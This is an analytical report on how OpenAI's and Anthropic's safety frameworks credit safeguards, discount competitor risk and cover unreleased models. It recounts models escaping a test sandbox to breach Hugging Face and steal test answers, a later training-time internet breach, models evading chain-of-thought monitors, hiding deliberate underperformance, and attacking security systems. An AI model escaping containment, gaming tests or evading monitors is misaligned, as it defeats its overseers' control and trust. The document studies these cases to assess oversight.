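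In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its access program for security professionals, hoping for benefits like those from Project Glasswing, which gave organizations securing critical software access to the Claude Mythos models. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. The figure is evidence of a large benefit, but it doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities the partners would have found with ordinary safeguards in place.

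It also doesn't cover the risk if the vetting fails. The safeguards stopped none of the test attacks made with Red Team Access, so most of the protection at that level comes from vetting users and from any monitoring that continues afterward. An employee of a trusted firm could misuse the access, or a criminal could steal the login, and few other protections would be there to stop them.

OpenAI says that identity checks, limits on use and measures to stop banned users from returning could support a claim of trust-based access. The only test it suggests is to widen access gradually while monitoring for abuse. That can catch careless misuse, but a patient attacker might behave well until the company relaxes its controls. A better test would be to have red-teamers apply for access under false pretenses and count how many get in.

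A company that doesn't yet trust its user vetting can decline to credit it as a safeguard and keep blocking high-risk requests. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. It said it expected to block high-risk security work, such as penetration testing, until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors." This meant turning away legitimate professionals, because the same actions can be part of an authorized test or a real attack.

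### Credit for safeguards that are still planned

No insurer would lower a premium because a warehouse owner had ordered sprinklers. A company preparing to release a model may be in a similar position, with a filter that works in the laboratory but isn't yet running, or a monitoring team it hasn't finished hiring.

OpenAI's Safeguards Report covers the "planned safeguards" that a release needs, but OpenAI tells its advisory group to base its judgment on the safeguards "in place" and how well they work. A model at the High level must also have adequate safeguards before release. The sensible reading is that a plan can support conditional approval, but the company can't count the reduction in risk until the safeguard is working.

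The wording is looser for models at the Critical level. Under OpenAI's table of thresholds, the halt on their development ends once the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, which it can do long before building them. Elsewhere, the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development. If both rules apply, specifying the safeguards ends the automatic halt, but work can resume only with them in place. Someone who read only the table could think the rule is much weaker.

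Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe the safeguards in place on a given date and can include measures the company plans "to implement shortly." If its practice later differs from the description, Anthropic must either correct the practice or track and report the change, generally in a later report. These reports come out every three to six months, so the public might not learn for half a year that a planned safeguard was late.

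Anthropic's roadmap shows how much plans can change. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from May 15 to September 30 because it thought other security work would bring larger benefits sooner. By October it had built the prototypes and considered the goal broadly achieved, although it had not focused on the corresponding physical security. While reconsidering which alignment goals were most useful, it retired one on checking that its models follow their published principles. The automated red-teaming system was ready more than two months early. These changes may have been sensible, but a risk assessment that had counted the security projects from their original date would have been wrong for at least four months.

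### How sure does a company have to be?

The main criticism of these standards is that they don't specify how strong the evidence must be. ailabwatch accepted that OpenAI's suggested routes to preventing misuse were valid in principle, but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice."

The newsletter also objected to some of the evidence OpenAI might accept. One suggested measure is how often jailbreaks occurred in earlier releases. A low number could show that ordinary users rarely succeed, but it is weak evidence that a new model would withstand a skilled team that keeps attacking it. The measure is more useful for a harm that would take many separate misuses than for one that a single team could cause.

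For a misaligned model, too, OpenAI can rely on one or more of several claims, including that the model has good values or follows instructions. ailabwatch argued that behavioral tests can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because it might take a harmful action only very rarely. If a model took such an action once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 10 percent chance of catching it. A model that can recognize a test could be even harder to catch. OpenAI could rely instead on oversight that would stop even a hostile model, but the framework doesn't require this.

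Anthropic's "strong argument" has drawn a similar response. The new policy is flexible by design and the company can change it at any time, so thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust" and called the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The post also pointed to a difficulty in separating Anthropic's own plans from its industry recommendations. If the recommendations describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, then by Anthropic's account anything less is not enough.

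The companies answer that nobody knows how to write a precise standard yet. OpenAI notes that many of the techniques it lists need further research, and says its examples are meant to explain its thinking. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. It also argues that attackers keep adapting, so it can maintain the rigor of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers."

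Those are good reasons not to guarantee how a safeguard will perform next year, but a company could still say what result would be too weak today. For example, OpenAI could announce that it will hold back a model if expert red-teamers can get complete help with a known biological weapon in less than 200 hours. That would commit it to a test and a response without promising that no attacker will ever succeed. OpenAI already has to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so it would mainly have to publish a number it is supposed to have.

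Attackers could use a precise published figure to estimate how much work to expect. Anthropic already redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling them too much about its protections. But a company could give the exact threshold to outside reviewers and publish only whether the safeguard met it. Anthropic's rules for external review come close to allowing this, since reviewers receive the Risk Report with almost nothing removed and then publish their judgment of its reasoning. For now, Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model's ability to help make biological weapons doesn't by itself trigger a review.

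## Can a company discount risk that others would create anyway?

A safeguard earns credit because it lowers the risk from a company's own model. Several frameworks also allow a discount that needs no safeguard at all. The company compares the world with its model to the world without it, and counts only the difference, which is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = total risk with the company's model − total risk without it

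If a rival already offers a similar model with weak protections, a company's own model may add little risk even though it is dangerous. A warehouse owner could likewise argue that sprinklers hardly matter because the timber yard next door may burn the building down anyway. Capability thresholds also use baselines, but these are mostly fixed, whereas a baseline made of competitors' current models becomes less strict whenever a competitor gets careless.

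*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found at least six companies whose frameworks made this comparison explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for it. The practice is unusual in other industries. As Williams and colleagues point out, it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but to require that the new system be no more dangerous.

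### OpenAI's clause

Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one capability area if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

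The last condition stops OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but it sets no fixed minimum. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still have stronger ones. The framework also doesn't define a "meaningful" increase.

A less noticeable passage may matter more. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments," meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. None of the conditions above applies to this factor, so a careless rival could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

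### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

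As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. Since the February 2026 rewrite, it starts from what it will do alone, and goes further if others do or if it has a clear lead. For example, it had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The nearest equivalent is now an industry-wide recommendation that applies at a higher level of capability.

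Anthropic sets disclosure and approval rules for the argument that it can go ahead because it adds little to the existing risk. If it relies partly on this argument after concluding that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, its Risk Report must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role," the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer.

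These rules make the argument visible, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify. Anthropic also doesn't define the line between "partly" and "major", which determines who has to sign.

Appendix A of the policy contains promises that depend on competitors. A "highly capable" model there is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay its own work? |
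|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, as needed |
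| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or so secretive that nobody can tell whether it is careless. The rewrite was meant to prepare for that situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table leaves out, but this is a statement of intent that nobody could hold the company to.

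### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's case for the split runs roughly as follows:

1. The public faces the combined risk from all developers, so what one company does settles only part of it.
2. If one company stops to build better safeguards, the others can keep training and releasing models.
3. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
4. The company that stopped falls behind, and loses much of its ability to do safety research and influence how AI develops.
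5. A pause by one careful company could therefore leave the world less safe, so a company shouldn't promise one without regard to what others do.

OpenAI argues more narrowly that a rival's unprotected model limits how much risk OpenAI's own safeguards can remove. The burden of running safeguards is part of the background to both arguments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, which a competitor without such monitoring would avoid.

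Step 1 is hard to dispute. Steps 2 to 4 depend on how long the pause lasts and how close the rivals are. A two-week delay by a company with a six-month lead wouldn't give control to anyone else. The argument also assumes that the company stays more careful than its rivals, which becomes less true each time it relaxes a safeguard to keep up with them.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it applies to pausing and gives much less support to weakening a filter for biological weapons questions, since a company can usually run the filter and stay at the frontier. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this difference, because its promise to maintain its existing weapons protections doesn't depend on what competitors do.

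### Five developers, each adding a little

Suppose five companies have equally capable models. With good safeguards, each adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 0.5 percent. (Adding the chances is accurate enough when they are this small.) One of the five, Company E, then releases a model with weak safeguards, which raises its own contribution to 1 percentage point and the total to 1.4 percent.

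Each of the other four companies has a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if it stays safer than the worst company and adds no more than a quarter to the existing total risk. One after another, they let their contributions rise from 0.1 points to 0.4 points.

| Event | Added risk, in percentage points | Increase over the previous total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E releases with weak safeguards | 0.9 | 180% | 1.4% |
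| A relaxes | 0.3 | 21% | 1.7% |
| B relaxes | 0.3 | 18% | 2.0% |
| C relaxes | 0.3 | 15% | 2.3% |
| D relaxes | 0.3 | 13% | 2.6% |

Companies A to D have all complied with their clauses, and each is still much safer than E, yet together they have nearly doubled the risk that E left behind. The later a company relaxes its safeguards, the smaller its increase looks, because the earlier increases have become part of its baseline. Any one of the four could also correctly say that shutting down completely would reduce the total risk only to 2.2 percent.

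The Frontier Model Forum has called this danger "risk creep," and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog in slowly heating water. They also describe a faster version in which one defector prompts many companies to lower their safeguards at once. In the example, all four companies could cite E on the same day, and each would calculate its increase from 1.4 percent without counting the other three.

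Whether the risks add up like this depends on the threat. The marginal argument works best if the only danger comes from attackers who can choose freely among the five models. They would choose E's, so the other four companies could relax their safeguards without adding much risk. The argument doesn't work for a model that sabotages its own developer, because A's model can do that whatever E has released. Accidents also tend to increase with the number of users, and someone may be able to combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

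The clauses also treat competitors' behavior as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, instead describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals copy them. If he is right, a company that relaxes its safeguards adds more than its own 0.3 points to the total. If B, C and D would have kept theirs as long as A did, A's decision added 1.2 points. A company that claims to lead the industry by example should include some of that effect in its marginal risk.

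### Knowing what a rival has done

These calculations assume that a company knows how capable and well protected its rivals' models are. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can usually know this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's model is harder, especially from press releases and model cards that may exaggerate performance or report results from different tests.

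Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and others don't show in a model's behavior. The likely mistakes all favor relaxing a company's own safeguards, since a company that overrates a rival's model or misses some of that model's protections will conclude that the world is already more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is a sensible response, and testing one another's models, as companies have sometimes done, could help. But OpenAI doesn't say what would count as confirmation.

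### The reaction to Anthropic's rewrite

Much of the reaction in February 2026 concerned the pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." In thezvi's summary, Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

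The old policy already included the exception for careless competitors, but in a footnote. According to GovAI, many people had thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic had failed to correct them. Some of them now trusted the company's other commitments less.

GovAI's analysis gives the strongest arguments on each side. Against the rewrite, it says that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning that could have pushed governments to solve the collective-action problem. Publishing a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway won't have that effect. Other companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may treat the change as permission to weaken their own. If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning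 harder for regulation.

In the rewrite's favor, GovAI points to the problems with keeping the promise. Anthropic could have actually paused and fallen behind, or it could have used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that the marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would have had such serious consequences for it. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, but it came to prefer an openly weaker policy with more reporting to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept.

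That is a good argument for being open about the exception, but a weaker one for how little Anthropic now promises to do alone. GovAI itself suggests that the company could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level, with relatively little downside. Anthropic also still has a reason to understate marginal risk under the new policy, although the board and the Trust must now approve any decision based mainly on marginal risk.

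### Has anyone used such a clause?

No company appears to have publicly invoked one by early December 2026. OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment, and there is no sign that it has. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September and said the model required stronger safeguards. Its advisory group could still have given some weight to rivals' models under the general provision, which requires no announcement.

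In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen." It has also had less need to discount risk that others would create anyway, because it maintained that the risk from its models was low in absolute terms. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, though it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research.

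That threshold matters for the promises in Appendix A. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met it. If the expected models count as ones Anthropic "will imminently develop," they satisfy half of the condition in the table's first row. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic is unlikely to have that evidence, because OpenAI and Google are so close behind.

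## Do the rules apply to models that have not been released?

The future models that Anthropic described to its investors had not yet been released, and frameworks usually require less of a company before release than at release. A company trains a model, tests it, lets its own staff and systems use it (internal deployment), and then offers it to customers. If a duty begins only when customers get access, a serious accident before then may not break any rule.

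### When each duty begins

At the High level, most of OpenAI's duties apply only if it releases the model. Only the security controls must be in place earlier, during development.

OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before a "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity. It worries that such a model, if it could also act alone for long periods, might get around the monitoring and the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that constrain it. OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk too. But version 2 doesn't define "large-scale" or say whether running a model in a test counts as deploying it.

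OpenAI makes no similar exception for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model would do most of its work inside the company, yet OpenAI's table lists only security controls for it. OpenAI would also require its usual misalignment report if the model could act alone for long periods, but it has put off deciding which safeguards must be ready before internal use.

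The Critical level provides protection during development only if OpenAI notices the ability in time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes testing during training as typical, but OpenAI makes it conditional. The company assesses a checkpoint, a saved version of an unfinished model, if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release.

| Stage | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
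|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security controls | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, then continue only with them in place | No duty to report |
| Testing | Security controls | Same as training | No duty to report, unless testing counts as internal deployment |
| Internal deployment | Security controls; for cybersecurity, also safeguards against misalignment if the deployment is large-scale | Same as training | Report only if misalignment or automated-research risk is significantly greater than in models already reported |
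| Public release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Same test, for more dangerous abilities | Report on every model |

### Which internal models does Anthropic report on?

Anthropic includes an internal model in a Risk Report if it determines that the risks the model could pose from high-stakes misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. It always includes internal models that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

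The report could therefore omit an internal model that is far better than its predecessors at helping with biological weapons, as long as the model is no more autonomous than they are. A thief or a dishonest employee could misuse that model even if it were never released. Anthropic does consider weapons risk when it decides whether a new public model needs its own analysis, so the omission applies only to internal models. Strong hacking skills also don't put an internal model in the report unless Anthropic thinks they add to the misalignment or research risk. The policy doesn't define internal deployment, so a model that is still in training or testing may not qualify.

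The comparison with earlier models also leaves out moderate increases in risk. If a model in the last report scores 10 on some scale of misalignment risk, and Anthropic regards an increase of more than 50% as significant, the next report will omit internal models that score 12 and 14 but include one that scores 16. Unreported models don't raise the baseline, so a series of small increases will eventually require a report. But if Anthropic releases the model that scores 14 and reports on it, the baseline rises to 14, and the next internal model has to score more than 21 to be included.

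Since July 2026, each report has also had a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, and describes Anthropic's models and activities as of that date. Anthropic introduced the coverage date because it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards, which is difficult if staff have to add last-minute changes. Any long report needs a cutoff, but this one can add to the delay. If a report published on October 31 has a coverage date of October 1, it doesn't have to mention a model that staff started using on October 2. The next report could come out as late as April 30, almost seven months after staff started using the model.

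A separate rule shortens the wait for the riskiest models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any it has publicly analyzed. However, the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. Later reports must also discuss whether decisions to deploy such models internally between reports still seem reasonable.

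### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while OpenAI was testing them. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that the models escaped from a locked-down test environment, reached the open internet and then breached Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

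The test was ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. OpenAI's production safeguards for its public models, which include refusals, filters and monitoring, were not fully in place during the test. A test that gives no credit for safeguards has to lower some of them, so OpenAI was relying on the sandbox. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the production safeguards would have prevented the incident, and in November it wrote that the incident had shown why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

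Monitoring could have served as a second layer. OpenAI had concentrated it on internal deployments and major training runs, which it thought carried the most risk, and did not apply it to every run in which a model could use tools. After the incident, it expanded the monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the models breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI designed the new system knowing what had gone wrong, but the result suggests that staff would have had more than a day to stop the models if the new monitoring had been in place.

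Khaleej Times reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their models during cybersecurity tests.

It is hard to say which of OpenAI's rules should have prevented the breach. Sol was at the High level, so OpenAI needed safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but it could argue that a test is not a deployment. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI had said in February that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, didn't need them because it lacked that autonomy. OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance might apply, since escaping a sandbox gets around oversight, but its scope clause doesn't specify which internal cases it covers.

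### Had those models reached the Critical level?

If either model was Critical, OpenAI's duties would have begun in development, so the distinction between testing and deployment would not have mattered. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

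Several experts told Nolan that the models might qualify. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Johnson said that on a plain reading he agreed, but noted that the flaws the models had used might not cover all severity levels. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

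The breach is weak evidence for the first route, which requires success against many critical systems. It fits the second better, since the models worked out for themselves how to get the answers. Version 2 gives no way to settle whether their strategy was new or whether Hugging Face was a well-protected target.

OpenAI wrote on August 7 that it had assessed Sol as High, but did not mention a rating for the unreleased model. In September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so the unreleased model evidently had not received that rating. OpenAI had restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical ability. The experts asked whether a successful attack on another company should have raised the same doubt about the unreleased model. OpenAI did not address that question in its August and September posts on Astra.

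### How OpenAI paused work on Astra

Astra was not involved in the breach, but the two cases overlapped. OpenAI stopped some work because of the incident and some because of Astra's own test results:

| Start | What OpenAI stopped | How the work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July, immediately after the incident | Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI cleared each type of work separately, some of it under new controls |
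| After the incident, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | OpenAI strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| August 7 | Internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Staff had to move the work to environments that did |
| On hold as of August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI restarted it on August 28 under new safety and security requirements |

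The August 7 pause followed tests completed over the previous few days. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model had access to tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

OpenAI said a significant number of research workloads were still paused under these restrictions as of August 18. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not continue their work until it met the requirements, however long that took.

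OpenAI continued some development of Astra, namely training and testing that met the new rules, along with smaller-scale work. If version 2's instruction to "halt further development" already applied on August 7, OpenAI seems to have done less than the instruction required. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet designated the model Critical, and that by then it had specified at least some of the controls it wanted. The second answer would be enough only if those controls amounted to a Critical standard.

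### What standard did Astra have to meet?

Version 2 refers readers to an appendix for the High standard on misuse, misalignment and security, but its Critical entries have no such reference. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It rated Astra Critical on September 1, 2026, without having published an update.

OpenAI instead described its requirements in the post that announced the rating. Its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on well-protected systems with Astra. They also had to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, both during development and after release. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met the general test of sufficiently minimizing severe harm. It released the model two days later but initially limited the most advanced cyber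 abilities to a small group of testers.

The published evidence was more specific than the standard. In tests that used jailbreaks to ask for prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test without the cyber safeguards it uses in production, so the result is some evidence of Astra's own tendencies.

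These are large improvements, but OpenAI published no pass mark for either test, so outsiders can't tell whether an 8.5 percent failure rate was low enough. OpenAI was also deciding what the standard required while judging whether Astra met it. The standard may have been demanding, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI chose it before knowing the results.

OpenAI monitors models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in this reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected, and it could also hide deliberately poor performance on tests. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior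 as Sol did. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect less misbehavior from Astra, but also to give its monitors less credit for catching it.

OpenAI also requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. The public learned about this on the day of release, when OpenAI also published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card has less than a page under its heading on internal deployment, although other sections also draw on internal use. A system card published with a public model can describe the earlier stages only after they are over.

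### New rules since September

On September 20, another OpenAI model used a network configuration error during training to gain limited access to the live internet. This time the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

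This is stronger evidence for the monitoring than the replay was, because OpenAI did not know about the problem in advance. It is also more worrying evidence about containment, because OpenAI had spent two months strengthening it.

Nine days later, OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases in training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that companies should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Its broad definition of development included design, training, fine-tuning and the addition of safeguards.

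OpenAI's proposal covers only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the proposal's guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating and check whether a model can tell that it is being tested. They should use versions of the model to attack its sandbox, then close the gaps they find. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and have a system that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

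The most complete account of OpenAI's current rules is a post from November 18, which describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. In research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet rely on a model's alignment, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. In internal deployment, employees who use a model for practical work may connect it to the internet, company messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, monitoring and limits on what the model can do. It now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. IT之家 reported that a central control can stop further output from a research run within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

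These rules fill much of the gap in version 2. A model rated High no longer has to be in "large-scale" use before OpenAI monitors it, and a model in training gets protection whatever its rating. OpenAI also says it has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its standards.

OpenAI does not appear to have written the reviews described in its November post into a new framework yet, which makes them harder to enforce than the rules in version 2. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards of every model that reaches a threshold, and employees can report violations through a formal process. The November post says only that the group "may" review decisions about moving to the next stage, and it sets no criteria for passing the reviews. An employee could report a skipped review as a breach of version 2 only if version 2 also required that review.

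### Should frameworks cover research?

The Hugging Face incident is evidence against a common reason for applying the rules only from release, that a model can do little harm before outsiders have access to it. The attack involved no malicious user, and it happened at a stage when safeguards are often weakest, because developers remove some of them to measure a model's abilities and may not yet know how well aligned it is. Monitoring that starts only when a model reaches customers would miss this danger.

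Internal models may also have access that no customer gets. In its threshold for misaligned systems, Anthropic warns that AI used extensively inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained, or the evidence used to judge their safety. Such manipulation could affect every later model, including those that pass a careful review before release. Anthropic therefore has good reason to include internal models in its reports when this risk rises. Its narrower treatment of weapons risks is harder to justify, because a stolen model is dangerous even if the company never released it.

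If most duties begin at release, a company also has an incentive to keep its strongest model for its own research, because it can avoid or postpone those duties. That might reduce misuse by the public, but it would leave the most capable model under the fewest rules.

The main argument against wider coverage is that reviews would take too much staff time. A leading developer may run thousands of small experiments for every model it releases. If a company ran 2,000 experiments a month and spent two hours reviewing each, it would need 4,000 hours a month, or about 25 full-time reviewers, who would probably learn to approve most requests quickly. If it instead spent 40 hours on each of its 20 most powerful runs, it would need 800 hours, or five reviewers. The time required is therefore a reason to choose carefully which research to cover, but not much of a reason to exclude all of it.

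Restrictions can also delay safety work. After the July incident, OpenAI had to move safety and alignment research to the new secure environments along with everything else, though it gave that research priority. A rule that stops all use of a dangerous model would prevent research on how to control it.

A related objection is that companies learn things from limited use that they don't learn from tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that behaved badly during limited internal use, in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests and monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. The experience supports trying a model with a small group before releasing it widely. It also supports putting safeguards in place for that group, because the existing tests had not revealed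 how the model would behave.

Another reason for companies to resist public reporting on unreleased models is that a report could reveal their progress to competitors and help thieves identify which model is worth stealing. Redaction or confidential review could reduce this risk, and a company could still monitor the model under either. The duty to protect a model can therefore begin before the duty to publish a detailed report about it.

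The hardest objection is that nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained, so a safety case written at that stage has to rely on forecasts and on earlier models. If the forecast is wrong, the company may approve a dangerous run or delay a harmless one. Containment and monitoring depend less on the forecast, since a company can use them on any run above a certain size or with access to certain tools. It can then require stronger evidence about alignment as the model gains access to more systems. OpenAI's November rules follow roughly this order. The September escape shows why monitoring has to begin while a model is still in training.

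## What happened when real models tested the wording?

OpenAI's rule about "large-scale internal deployment" had caused a public dispute five months before the Hugging Face incident. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out.

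OpenAI's doubts came from three tests. The model did as well as its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles and scored about 90 percent on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. It also completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries. No earlier OpenAI model had met the company's thresholds on all three. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary for a High rating, but not sufficient.

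Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore a new California law that requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. The group argued that a High cybersecurity rating required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over extended periods.

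### Where the autonomy condition appears

OpenAI's framework does mention autonomy in connection with High cybersecurity. The argument is about which column of its table of Tracked Categories the condition is in:

| Column | Entry for High cybersecurity, shortened | Mentions autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model automates whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | No |
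| Associated risk of severe harm | More and larger cyberattacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring could leave OpenAI unable to track its other risks | Yes |
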